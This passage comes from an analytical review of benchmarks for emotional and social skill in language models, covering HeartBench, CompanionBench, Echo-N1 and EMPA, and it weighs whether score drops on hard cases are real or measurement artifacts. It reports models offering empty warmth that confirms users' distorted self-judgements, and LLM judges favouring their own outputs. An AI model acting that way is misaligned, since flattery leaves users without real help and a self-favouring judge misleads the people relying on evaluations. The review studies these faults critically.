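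The last mistake, warmth in place of substance, is the hardest to notice. A user writes, "I failed again. I'm stupid and I always will be." The model answers, "I'm so sorry. Your feelings are completely valid, and I'm here for you." This sounds kind, but it does not challenge "I always will be" and may seem to confirm it. The model could have said, "Failing twice really hurts. Did the same part go wrong both times?" That reply takes the disappointment seriously and treats the failure as something with a cause.

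Most of these habits do little harm in easy conversations, and some are right. Many people who mention a problem do want advice, and news that sounds good usually is good. In a hard case, the message is misleading if taken at face value, so the usual habit produces the wrong reply.

One misreading can make a model fail most of a case's criteria at once, which could explain why scores fall so much further than difficulty seems to rise. A model that congratulates the unpaid therapist has missed the joke, the exhaustion and the wish for sympathy, so a small change in the user's wording makes it lose nearly all the points. This is an inference, because HeartBench reports scores by ability, not how often models fail several criteria in the same case.

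### Which abilities give way

In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) scored ten abilities separately in live conversation. They tested 28 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 500 simulated users in Chinese and in English. Each conversation lasted 20 turns. Three judges from different companies then rated each ability from 1 to 10.

Recognising, understanding and validating an emotion are three of the ten abilities. Three others are closer to what hard conversations seem to require. Emotion regulation means helping the user calm down or see things differently. Holding ambiguity means staying with a user who isn't ready for a solution. Calibrated challenge means questioning a user's distorted judgement of themselves after acknowledging the feeling behind it.

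CompanionBench's rules for when each ability counts are some of the clearest support for the second view. Recognition counts in every conversation, but challenge counts only when three conditions hold: the user condemns themselves wholesale, either the judgement is distorted or the user wants the model to endorse a distortion, and there is no crisis. A benchmark of calm conversations therefore wouldn't test challenge, however many cases it had.

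The rules also make regulation and holding mutually exclusive, so a model needs both abilities and has to know which one the user needs at the time. Suggesting a walk may be good regulation when a user has just asked how to cope, but it is a failure of holding when the user is still explaining what happened.

The results follow a similar division. All the models did well on safety, where even the weakest scored 7.56. Regulation and challenge scores were low even for the best models. Weaker models could still recognise, understand and validate emotions to some extent, but they did much worse at regulation, holding and challenge. The score for holding fell from 8.6 to 3.08.

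That cliff-like drop is between the best model and the weakest, not between easy cases and hard ones. It shows which abilities weak models lack, but not that a strong model loses them when a conversation gets harder.

Liu, Chai and colleagues found that models most often failed by offering warmth in place of substance. Empty encouragement and forced cheerfulness were among the most common faults for almost every model. The team scored abilities separately from deductions for faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.780 out of 1 for its abilities but 0.548 after deductions, and the weakest model fell from 0.395 to 0.017.

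Another measure tracks how far the simulated user opens up. Each user has things to disclose at three levels: surface (0), middle (1) and core (2). The user reveals the deeper ones only when the model's behaviour earns it, and withdraws if the model judges, lectures or rushes them. No model came close to the core level within 20 turns, and the average scores ranged from 0.96 to 1.43.

Models that were better at holding tended to get users to open up further, even with overall ability controlled for. The correlation was 0.58 in English and 0.38 in Chinese. The correlations for challenge were negative, at −0.54 in English and −0.30 in Chinese. Correlations across 28 models don't prove a cause, but these suggest that challenging users risks making them less open. A model rewarded in training for keeping users open and comfortable might learn to avoid challenging them, and so have no practice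 when a user needs it.

All three models designed for role-play ranked near the bottom of CompanionBench, with their largest deficits in holding, challenge and validation. Role-play also dominated the first stage of Echo-N1's training. Echo-N1 wasn't tested on CompanionBench, but if it shares these deficits, the two views may describe the same fault. Training that gives a model no practice in an ability would leave the model without it, and this would show only in cases that require the ability.

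The scores come from model judges, and the team hasn't yet checked them against ratings by human experts. Running the judges a second time gave almost the same ranking, but the judges could have made the same mistakes both times.

### Understanding a person and answering them

When a model congratulates the unpaid therapist, it may have missed the joke, or it may have understood the joke and still replied badly. The two failures would involve different abilities, and four studies try to separate understanding from responding.

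In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2025 on 480 items in Chinese and English. Some items measure perception or cognition and have a correct answer. For example, the model must identify which emotion a person feels or judge how serious a crisis is. In other items, the model writes a reply in an open conversation. The team compared these replies in pairs and rated the models with Elo, a system from chess in which a player's rating rises with each win.

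GPT-5 answered 63.0% of the Chinese questions correctly, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro with 64.3%, but ranked last of the nine models in Chinese conversation. Kimi K2 answered only 51.8% correctly but ranked second in conversation. In direct comparisons between the two in Chinese, GPT-5 won 11.5% of those that didn't end in a draw.

One test case shows what went wrong. A woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. ByteDance's Doubao expressed the hurt she had not voiced. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options. Lv and colleagues call this "solution-output mode".

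GPT-5's low rating was partly due to its style. In English, it had the second-highest rating for emotion regulation but the lowest for natural expression, so a user might have received useful help in an unappealing form.

Models were also worse at understanding hidden emotions than apparent ones. In Chinese, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 66.9% for apparent emotions to 57.6% for hidden ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 67.0% to 48.2%. Claude was level with the top two models on apparent emotions but ranked sixth on hidden ones. In English, no model got more than 38.3% of the hidden emotions right.

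In one of these items, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature" without explaining why. The junior colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the colleague felt a sense of grievance, mistaking polite resistance for hurt feelings. The correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. A model that makes this mistake with a defensive user will offer comfort when the user wants to be taken seriously.

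Lv and colleagues come closest to comparing easy and hard cases when they compare apparent and hidden emotions. That comparison supports the idea that inferring what people leave unsaid is partly a separate ability. The gap between answering questions and conversing supports the more general point that a good score in one format is weak evidence about performance in another.

*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) separately scored models' analyses and replies on the same cases. It used 312 real dialogues from a Chinese social networking app, each ending with a difficult message such as a veiled refusal or a test of the other person's commitment. Eight models analysed the message and then wrote a reply on the user's behalf. Three annotators rated each analysis and each reply 0, 5 or 10, and the score was the average of their ratings.

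Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.04 for identifying the other person's motivation, above the human expert's 5.68. For the reply, it scored 5.94, below the human's 6.40. Most other models trailed the human by at least a full point.

This comparison is suggestive but has weaknesses. The only human expert was a graduate student. The models wrote longer and more detailed analyses, and the scoring rewarded depth. To earn a 10, a reply also had to take control of the conversation and convey personal charisma, which is more useful when courting someone than when talking to someone who is grieving.

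Huang and colleagues found that analysing the message first often didn't improve the reply, as it should if poor understanding were the main obstacle. For every model, annotators preferred the reply written without prior analysis more than half the time. The average scores are less one-sided, and GPT-4o's rose from 4.54 to 5.07 when it analysed the message first. Still, there is no sign that analysis reliably makes the replies as good as the models' understanding.

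A follow-up experiment with four models suggests that the missing ability was deciding how to use an insight about the other person, which seems to be a separate skill from having the insight. All four models gave worse replies without the step of choosing a communication strategy, but the two Doubao models gave better replies without the step of analyzing the other person's motivation.

The models were weakest at analysing euphemism, ambiguity, irony and vagueness. They did better when the other person openly challenged the user's worth or sincerity. This agrees with the results on hidden emotions, so the advantage in analysis is smallest when the user says least.

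*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 17,676 human votes on 15 models in 5,702 scenarios. In one scenario, a successful founder has coffee with a former colleague whose department is facing cuts, and the founder isn't sure whether to talk about work. The model states what its character thinks about the other person, then writes what the character says or does. Annotators compare two models' answers and explain their preferences.

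The annotators' comments support the claim that models often fail at action, even in single replies. Six of the ten most common themes concerned behaviour, such as calming a conflict or seeing a matter through to the end. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is action rather than understanding. That conclusion is too strong, because they also report that comments on the models' reasoning about mental states were overwhelmingly negative, and annotators may have more to write about what a character does.

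In the same study, four language models serving as judges matched the experts' verdict in only 43% to 45% of 152 comparisons, while human annotators matched it in 84%, which is a reason for caution about automatic scores. Yes-or-no criteria seem easier to judge. In HeartBench, the model judge agreed with the majority of human experts on 87% of the criteria the experts checked.

An older benchmark suggests that the gap between knowing and doing grows over a sequence of decisions. *SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 153 branching stories in which a model plays the main character and chooses what to say. It measures how often the character reaches its social goal and tests the underlying abilities with separate multiple-choice questions. In Chinese, the average human beat the best model by 23.8 percentage points at reaching goals but by only 3.2 on the ability questions.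 In English, the gaps were 17.2 and 4.6 points.

Chen and colleagues also found that models tended to choose friendly, positive behaviour even when it made the character fail. This resembles the more recent finding about warmth and substance. The models tested are now old, so the exact gaps are weak evidence about current models.

However, a large gap in outcomes doesn't require a missing ability. A path through one of these stories involves five or six choices on average. Suppose a person makes a good choice 95% of the time and a model 90% of the time. The person has a 77% chance of making five good choices in a row and the model has a 59% chance, so a 5-point gap per choice becomes an 18-point gap in the result. Small weaknesses could also accumulate in a live conversation, such as those in the Echo-N1 test, until the user stops listening. Hard cases might then need only the ordinary abilities,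 but with fewer mistakes.

### One general ability or several

If the abilities are really separate, different models should do best in different kinds of conversation. Wang and colleagues found this in their votes. Their rankings for conflict, friendship, family and romance correlated only weakly with one another. These differences are unlikely to be just noise, because each ranking was consistent when the team split that category's data in half and compared the halves. HeartBench lacks this check. Its models each wrote replies to only 84 hard cases, and models with similar scores can easily change places on a set that small.

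Evidence from CompanionBench counts against this view. Its model rankings hardly changed between different kinds of users and scenarios, with rank correlations of about 0.82 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Liu, Chai and colleagues conclude that these groups differ in difficulty but not in which models do best. We would expect this if a general ability determined most of the result. The scores for recognition, understanding and validation also rose and fell almost together, so they may not measure three separate abilities. The scores for holding and challenge overlapped least with the others.

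Two features of CompanionBench help reconcile the two results. Its models' English scores ranged from 4.28 to 8.27, a spread wide enough to keep most of the ranking stable. Its conversations are also all about companionship, whereas Social Arena includes rivals, strangers and bosses. A model might be generally good or bad at companionship and still do unusually well or badly in a dispute with a boss.

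Neither study sorts its cases from easy to hard, though. HeartBench does, but of the three studies, its changes in rank are the least reliable. The evidence that models have uneven abilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that this unevenness causes the drops in hard cases.

A stable ranking is also compatible with the second view. If every model is bad at challenging a user, a case that requires it will lower all of their scores and may not change the ranking. A case that is harder in general would look the same on the leaderboard, and only separate scores for each ability could distinguish the two. CompanionBench gives some reason to suspect such a shared gap, since regulation and challenge are weak points even for the top models.

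## Third view: the test itself produces much of the drop

A test can show a sharp drop even when a model gets worse only gradually. If testers pick cases that models failed, the models will score badly on them. A pass mark can turn a slightly worse conversation into a failure, and in a small test a few unlucky results can look like a pattern. The third view is that effects like these account for much of the drop in HeartBench and in the Echo-N1 test.

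The case for this view applies general findings about measurement to the two benchmarks and doesn't rest on a published critique of either.

### Choosing cases by failure

Liu, Tu and colleagues chose HeartBench's 84 hard cases because leading models kept doing badly on them, so a low average on those cases is partly a result of the selection.

Splitting the cases this way produces a large gap even when scores decline steadily. In the invented ten-case benchmark, the slope model's three lowest scores average 55 and the other seven average 80, a gap of 25 points without any cliff. HeartBench's hard set is a similar share of the whole (28%) and its gap is only 16.45 points, so a gradual decline could easily produce the "difficulty precipice".

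Regression to the mean can widen the gap further. An extreme score is usually partly due to luck, so the next score on the same case tends to be less extreme.

Suppose a benchmark has 60 ordinary cases, on which a model typically scores 60, and 20 harder ones, on which it typically scores 40. In any one run, luck raises the score by 20 points on a quarter of each group, lowers it by 20 on another quarter and leaves the rest unchanged. The testers run the model once and put every case with a score of 40 or less in the hard set. That set then contains 15 of the harder cases, but also 15 ordinary ones on which the model was unlucky.

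| | Average in the first run | Average in a fresh run |
|---|---|---|
| Hard set (30 cases) | 36.7 | 50 |
| Other cases (50 cases) | 66 | 58 |
| Gap | 29.3 | 8 |

The model and the cases were the same in every run. The testers would report a gap of 29 points, but only 8 of those points reflect how hard the cases are.

Luck had some effect on HeartBench's scores, because the team ran the models at their default settings, which make the wording partly random. But luck probably mattered less than in the example, because the team looked for consistent failure. If each model has a one-in-four chance of bad luck on a case, four models will all be unlucky in only one case out of 256.

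Two other details weaken the objection. Liu and colleagues removed prompts on which their trial models scored too well, which took easy cases out of the normal set and so narrowed the gap. They also say that experts sorted the cases by how much emotional inference they require, but don't explain how this relates to the models' failures. If the experts largely chose the hard set, selection by failure matters much less.

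Running the same models again would show how much of the gap was luck. But if the hard set consists of cases that a few particular models failed, their shared habits shaped the set, and new runs would repeat the failures. Testing a model that wasn't used to choose the cases could show whether they are hard in general. The paper doesn't name the models used to choose the cases or mention running them again before reporting the results.

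Someone who thinks the drop is real could cite the changes in rank. If selection had lowered every model's score by the same amount, the order would have stayed the same, but Qwen3-235B fell from first to fifth.

This reply works only if the selection affects all models equally. Suppose two models each fail 20 of 100 cases. The testers build a hard set from the first model's 20 failures, so that model scores 0% on the hard set and 100% on the rest. The second model's failures are spread evenly across both sets, so it scores 80% on each. The first model appears to drop by 100 points on hard cases and the second appears not to drop at all, although they are equally good overall.

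The way HeartBench was built may have similarly enlarged Qwen3-235B's drop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the benchmark's criteria using sample replies from models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, looking for points on which models differ. If the same models also helped to pick the hard cases, their scores on those cases would fall further than other models' scores. This is a guess, but the changes in rank don't rule it out.

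This objection mostly doesn't apply to the difficulty labels in the Echo-N1 test, because Zhang, Sun and colleagues based them on the users' profiles rather than the models' scores. It does apply to the valleys, which the team found afterwards by looking for low points in its plots. The lowest of 30 scores from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard deviations below the mean. Every model will therefore have a low point somewhere, and a model with a larger standard deviation will have a deeper one, so Echo-N1's valleys add little evidence of instability beyond its large standard deviations.

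The averages may also explain part of the difference in standard deviation. A score between 0 and 100 has less room to vary when its average is near the top. For distance improvement, the largest possible standard deviation is about 26 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's average and about 46 with Echo-N1's, which is 75% more. We can't work out the expected spread from these limits, but they make the team's reported difference of 50% to 100% less surprising.

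### How thresholds turn a slope into a cliff

The best-known argument that scoring rules can produce sudden jumps is about model size. Researchers had reported that some abilities emerge abruptly once models become large enough. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how performance was measured, for example with all-or-nothing scoring.

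Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will get the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 70% per digit, it will succeed 17% of the time, and at 90%, 59% of the time. The model's arithmetic improves steadily, but its leaderboard scores make the ability seem to appear suddenly.

Scoring thresholds don't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed near chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores. So a scoring threshold is a reason to look at finer scores, but it doesn't prove that the underlying change was gradual.

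HeartBench has no pass mark, but its logarithmic formula can make a steady decline look something like a cliff. If a model loses one more point on a seven-point case with each step up in difficulty, its scores will be 100, 94, 86, 77, 67, 53, 33 and 0. On such a case, the gap between HeartBench's averages for normal and hard cases amounts to about one point.

HeartBench also gives a model zero for the whole prompt if it breaks a basic instruction, for example by speaking as the user instead of answering them. Its team calls this catastrophic failure. If it happened in 10 of the 84 hard-set cases, a model that usually scores 60 would lose about 7 points from its average, even if it showed as much empathy as usual in the other 74. The zero may still be fair, because such a reply is useless to the user.

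The rule may also have affected the ranking. Liu and colleagues say Ling-1T and Qwen3-30B held up well because they avoided "catastrophic failures". If they mean the failures that this rule penalizes, some changes in rank came from differences in how well models followed instructions rather than how well they handled difficult emotions. The paper doesn't report how often the rule applied.

The Echo-N1 test has more thresholds, including its pass marks and its limit of 45 turns. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues describe a procedure for EMPA in which the software also stops a conversation as soon as it detects success or failure, so a model that starts badly may never get the chance to recover. In 17 of the base model's 30 cases, the conversation ended at turn 12, and no conversation in the results table ended earlier.

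### A recount of Echo-N1's cases

Zhang, Sun and colleagues published a case-by-case table, which allows a closer look at these thresholds. The counts and calculations here come from adding up its rows and are not the team's own. The last case is counted as extreme because the rows match the team's totals for each difficulty level only if it is.

| Difficulty | Cases | Passed | Ran out of turns | Stopped early | Passed within 35 turns |
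|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Medium | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Hard | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Extreme | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 30 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 13 |

Each of the 17 successes in the table also has a code for the kind of success, so the mistake is more likely to be in the team's text, which gives 14, than in three separate table entries.

Echo-N1 passed 75% of the easy cases, 70% of the medium ones, 55% of the hard ones and 20% of the extreme ones. The cliff-like drop at the end is based on only five conversations. If Echo-N1's real chance of passing an extreme case were 40%, which would continue the decline fairly regularly, it would still pass at most one of the five about a third of the time.

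Five extreme cases are also too few to settle whether Echo-N1's performance has a cliff. It succeeded in 1 of them and in 16 of the 25 others. If difficulty made no difference to its chances, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 14% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The 95% Wilson interval, a range of plausible success rates for a small sample, runs from about 4% to 62% for the extreme cases, and its upper end is just below the 64% success rate on the others. This is weak evidence for a cliff, but it isn't evidence against one, because a test with five extreme cases could easily miss a real collapse.

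A case's position in the numbering is only loosely related to its difficulty label (the rank correlation is about 0.42), so a low point late in the plot doesn't show that greater difficulty caused the drop.

The turn limit matters more. Nine of Echo-N1's 13 failures were timeouts at turn 45, and three of its successes came between turns 40 and 44. If the limit had been 35 turns and the conversations had gone the same way up to that point, Echo-N1 would have passed 3 of the 11 hard cases instead of 6. The largest drop would then have been between medium and hard cases (from 60% to 27%), not between hard and extreme ones.

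Echo-N1 also failed in different ways at different difficulty levels, which a simple collapse in extreme cases wouldn't predict. Eight of its nine failures in hard and extreme cases were timeouts. Three of the four conversations that the software stopped early were in easy or medium cases. Judging by these endings, quick breakdowns were more common in the cases that were supposed to be easier.

### Low scores without a pass mark

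A timeout could mean that the user had almost reached the goal or that the conversation had made no progress for 45 turns. Continuous scores can distinguish these cases, unlike pass marks, and Echo-N1's valleys appeared in continuous scores such as distance improvement. This is a good reply to the argument from thresholds, and we can roughly check it.

In the conversion published by Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, distance improvement is 100 when the user reaches emotional balance, 50 when the user ends as far from it as at the start, and 0 when the user ends at least twice as far away. Echo-N1 averaged 69.76, so its users moved about 40% of the way to balance on average.

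That average combines successes and failures. Qwen3-235B passed 29 of the 30 cases, and its users moved 84% of the way to balance on average. Whatever happened in its one failure, users in its successes must have moved 83% to 90% of the way on average. If Echo-N1's 17 successes went equally well, users in its 13 failures ended an average of 18% to 27% farther from balance than they started. Even if the four conversations that stopped early got the lowest possible score, users in the nine timeouts would have moved less than a fifth of the way on average.

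So most of the timeouts were probably not near misses. A longer limit might have turned one or two of them into successes, but scores in the failed cases were much lower than in the successful ones. Near misses seem to be more typical of the best models. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues plotted the conversations of the top three models in EMPA and found that the few failures ended close to balance.

However, continuous scores also depend on how the test defines balance. Balance is zero on all three axes, so a user can overshoot it. The invented user who needed only 8 cognitive points but got one in each of 45 turns ends at +37 on the cognitive axis, with the other two axes unchanged. The distance from balance grows from 28 to about 46, which gives a distance improvement score of 18, compared with 50 for a model that achieved nothing.

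Echo-N1 almost certainly overshot in some of its conversations. Under the published formula, a conversation that ends exactly at balance can have a net score of at most about 144, and only if the user needed equal help on all three axes. Echo-N1 averaged 145.61 over all 30 cases, including the 13 it failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 28 cases and averaged 124.2. Unless the software stops each axis at zero, which neither paper mentions, some of Echo-N1's low distance scores come from too much of one kind of help.

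This fits the team's finding that Echo-N1 kept analysing the problem while users waited for emotional support. That is still a failure, since the users didn't get what they needed. But a model with the same mild bias in every conversation could score well in short cases and very badly in long ones, because the surplus grows with every turn. The size of the drop would then come partly from the test's geometry.

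Drops were shallower when the panel of four models rated whole conversations. If the panel's standard deviation of 6.6 for Echo-N1 describes the spread between cases and the scores follow a bell curve, Echo-N1's worst conversation would score about 62. That is clearly below its average of 75, but it matches Doubao's average and is not close to zero. However, the panel rarely seems to give very low scores, since it gave an average of 52 even to the base model, which failed every case.

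Another reply to the third view is that stronger models passed most of the 13 cases that Echo-N1 failed. With the same thresholds and turn limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all 13, Qwen3-235B passed 12 and Kimi K2 passed 11. The thresholds alone therefore can't explain why Echo-N1 failed.

But this doesn't show that Echo-N1's performance dropped suddenly. If every model declined at the same steady rate, the better ones would stay above the pass mark for longer, and the results would look much the same. The only two cases that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed were ones that Echo-N1 passed, in 38 and 40 turns. A single scale of difficulty can't explain that, so either the two models have different weaknesses or some of the results were due to chance.

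The turn counts are a better reason to think something specific went wrong for Echo-N1. Qwen3-235B needed about 18 turns on average in the nine cases where Echo-N1 timed out and about 16 in the cases Echo-N1 passed, so the two groups were almost equally hard for Qwen3-235B. In the cases Echo-N1 passed, it took about 1.7 times as many turns as Qwen3-235B. At that rate, it would have finished eight of the nine timed-out cases within the limit.

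This comparison is somewhat biased against the third view, because it estimates Echo-N1's usual pace only from conversations that finished in time. Echo-N1's pace also varied widely, and in five of its 17 successes it took at least two and a half times as many turns as Qwen3-235B. Still, the timeouts aren't well explained by Echo-N1 being equally slow with every user. It seems to have had particular trouble with certain users, although the users' difficulty labels only loosely predict which ones.

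## Whether the model, the simulated user or the judge fails

The three views disagree about what causes a low score. On the first two, the model has failed the user. On the third, the model may have had an unlucky run, the simulated user may have behaved oddly, or the judge may have misread the conversation. Echo-N1's turn counts suggested that it had particular trouble with certain users, but it had only one conversation with each of them, so the trouble may have been specific to those runs.

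### Splitting up the variation

A model's scores vary because some cases are harder for it than others and it does better in some runs of the same case. A different simulated user might also have reacted differently to the same reply, and a different judge might have scored the same conversation differently.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separated the first two sources for computer programming. They gave 16 models 99 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. The website's automatic tests decided whether each program worked, so there was no simulated user and very little room for a judge's opinion. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of a model's average score is

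variance = (B + W/R) / N

B is the variance between problems in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between runs of the same problem. Running each problem more times reduces only the second term, while adding problems reduces both.

On about 80% of problems in this test, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times, so running the problems again added little precision. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's margin of error by only 14%. These numbers don't apply to social conversation, because the models wrote single answers at a low temperature of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues say that longer conversations and less predictable judges need separate treatment. The method can still be used for social conversation if two terms are added.

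Suppose one simulated-user model and one judge handle every case. A simplified formula is then

variance = (B + W/R) / N + U + J

where U is how much the model's average would vary from one simulated-user model to another, and J is the same for judges. Neither term shrinks as N or R grows. If a judge likes a model's style, it likes it in every case, and a thousand more cases won't cancel the bias.

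Suppose B is 225, W is 400 and J is 16, with 30 cases, and ignore U. With one judge and one run per case, the typical error in the average is 6.1 points. Five runs per case reduce it to 5.1, and more runs cannot bring it below 4.8. With four independent judges and one run per case, the error would be 5.0, slightly lower than with one judge and five runs.

### What a second run would show

With one run per case, testers see only the sum of B and W. Echo-N1's results table has 17 passes and 13 failures. The model would produce such a table if it always passed with 17 of the users and always failed with the other 13, or if it had a 57% chance of passing with every user. If the first explanation were right, a second run would show the same 13 failures. If the second were right, about seven of those 13 cases would pass and about seven of the 17 earlier passes would fail.

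Luck probably explains only part of the result. Echo-N1 passed fewer of the harder cases, which is evidence against pure luck, but the evidence is weak because there were so few cases.

The papers on Echo-N1, EMPA and HeartBench report no repeated runs. EMPA can't serve as a repeat run of the earlier test, because it seems to reuse that test's scores.

The Echo-N1 test ran six models on 30 cases each, so repeating it would have taken only another 180 conversations. In the programming study, two or three runs per problem were enough for a rough estimate of the split.

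### Good runs and bad runs

There is some reason to expect runs to vary more in a long conversation than in a programming exercise. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, on tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems. In one condition the model received the full instruction at once, and in another a simulated user revealed it piece by piece over several turns. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition.

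The team defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, which is close to its best score, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instruction came in pieces, average performance fell by 39%. Aptitude fell by only about 15%, but unreliability more than doubled. So the models could still do most of the tasks, but their bad runs became much worse.

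Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at a complete answer too early and then built on their own mistakes. A companion model that offers advice in the second turn and then defends it for the next twenty would be making a similar error. If Echo-N1 behaves like this, some of its valleys are bad runs that could have happened with other users.

This result is only an analogy for hard social conversations, because the tasks had checkable answers and nobody was upset. The models also date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed. The result supports the third view less than it may seem to, because unreliability is a fault in the model, even if a single run makes it look like an inability to handle a particular user.

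Because HeartBench tests only single replies, chance probably explains less of its drop than of Echo-N1's valleys.

### The user on the other side

The simulated user can make a case too easy or too hard. SOTOPIA sensibly averaged each model's scores over several partner models, but the Echo-N1 test did not. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues cite earlier research that found general-purpose models too cooperative and idealised when they play users. Such a user thanks the model whenever it replies kindly, so almost every model passes.

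The thresholds and directors in Echo-N1 and EMPA are meant to keep simulated users from being too easy, but they could overcorrect. An actor told to be defensive might reject support that a real defensive person would grudgingly accept. If simulated users are too easy in ordinary cases and too stubborn in difficult ones, a gradual decline in the model's performance will look like a sudden drop.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri et al., 2026) found a pattern of this kind when it compared simulated customers with real participants from four countries on online shopping tasks. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the AI agent's performance on challenging tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Replacing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. These results show that errors in the simulated user can affect easy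 and hard cases differently, but shopping is too different from grief to show that the same thing happened to Echo-N1.

*SimulatorArena* is more encouraging. With simulated users based on detailed profiles, its ratings of AI assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings in maths tutoring and document writing. EMPA's persona cards are also detailed. One sample card describes a 23-year-old woman who has quit her job to study for an entrance exam and is irritated by slogans such as "Hard work always pays off". But the overall correlation could be good even if the most guarded simulated users were unrealistic, and the cliff depends on those users.

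Stronger models passed most of the cases that Echo-N1 failed, so badly written user descriptions probably don't explain most of the failures. The actor could still have performed badly in a particular run.

The roles of user and judge are also hard to separate in these tests. In EMPA, the judge's scores go to the director, which can then change how the user behaves. Suppose the judge wrongly penalises a reply in turn 10. The director may then make the user more defensive, so the judge's mistake gives the tested model a harder conversation. The testers would have to run the whole conversation again to correct this, because rescoring the finished transcript with a better judge wouldn't undo the change in the user's behaviour.

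The judge also affects a case's assigned difficulty, because it rates the user's description before the conversation starts. In EMPA's published key, a one-level change in the rating of how deeply the user has buried their feelings moves the affective starting point by 4 points. For the invented user who starts at −8, −24 and −12, changing the affective score from −24 to −20 reduces the distance from balance from 28 to 24.7. This 3.3-point drop is about three-quarters of the standard deviation that EMPA used to sort cases by difficulty, so a small disagreement between judges could change a case's label.

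### Judges that grade their own work

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the Echo-N1 test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on HeartBench's hard set. Each model judged its own answers, so both results may reflect self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own writing above equally good writing by others.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise their own summaries of news articles. When they trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it also grew. Removing the models' names from the replies therefore doesn't fully prevent this bias.

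Gemini's first place doesn't prove self-preference, however. Zhang, Sun and colleagues chose Gemini because it was good at understanding users, and a model that understands users well should also be good at supporting them. But Gemini's EPM-Q score was only 1.15 points above Qwen3-235B's, and a slight bias could account for a lead that small.

The individual cases don't show clearly whether Gemini favoured itself as judge. It was the only model to pass the extreme case about health, which looks suspicious. But it failed two cases that Echo-N1 passed, and both of those conversations ran to the 45-turn limit, which would be unlikely if the judging were strongly biased in its favour.

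Any bias in Gemini might also have helped Echo-N1. Gemini generated and rewrote the sample replies that the team used to train Echo-N1's empathy judge, and that judge then shaped how Echo-N1 writes. If Gemini gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, it may have scored Echo-N1 too high relative to Qwen3-235B or Kimi K2. Self-preference could have hidden part of Echo-N1's gap rather than created it.

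EMPA's results are somewhat reassuring if it used the same judge, as the carried-over scores suggest. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2 Pro, both from Google's rivals, scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude by more than 16 points.

HeartBench is more exposed to errors by its judge. Liu, Tu and colleagues justify using Claude as the judge partly by its "superior performance on our benchmark", but Claude itself scored that performance. More than one model should have judged the replies. That would have been simple, because the conversations don't depend on the judge and the 13 models wrote only 3,848 replies in total.

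### How well the safeguards work

EMPA's main safeguard is its rubric, which describes each level the judge can choose and requires the judge to quote evidence for its choice. Because language models tend to grade leniently, the instructions also tell the judge that negative scores are normal.

The experiment with gushing and jargon-filled replies tests this safeguard. Without the rubric, a judge that scored replies directly lowered the score in only 25.5% of the pairs and raised it by 1.65 points on average. With the rubric but without EMPA's geometry, the judge lowered the score in 85.9% of the pairs, slightly more often than with the full method. The reductions were small, but the rubric alone was enough to detect most of the bad replies.

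This is good evidence for using a rubric, with two reservations. In their table, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues attribute the raised scores to a direct judge, but in the text they attribute them to a measure of a reply's strength that ignores its direction, so it isn't clear which they tested. The rubric also includes an instruction to penalise this kind of reply, so the experiment mainly shows that the judge follows its instructions. It doesn't show that the judge would detect a subtler failure that the rubric's writers hadn't thought of.

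The Echo-N1 team's second safeguard was the panel of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel gave Gemini's own conversations an average of 90.0 and Qwen3-235B's an average of 81.9. If the panel's score is a plain average and the other three judges rated the two models equally, Gemini must have rated its own conversations 32 points above Qwen3-235B's. Such favouritism seems unlikely, so the panel's scores are better evidence for Gemini's first place than the EPM-Q scores are.

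The panel can't remove every influence of the judge, though, because it read conversations that Gemini, as the live judge, had already helped to steer. The four language models may also share preferences that people in distress don't, in which case their opinions aren't fully independent.

To check its judge, HeartBench had human experts score 30% of the data without knowing which model had written each reply. Agreement between the judge and the experts was 87%, which is respectable, but Liu, Tu and colleagues don't report it separately for the hard set, where it matters most.

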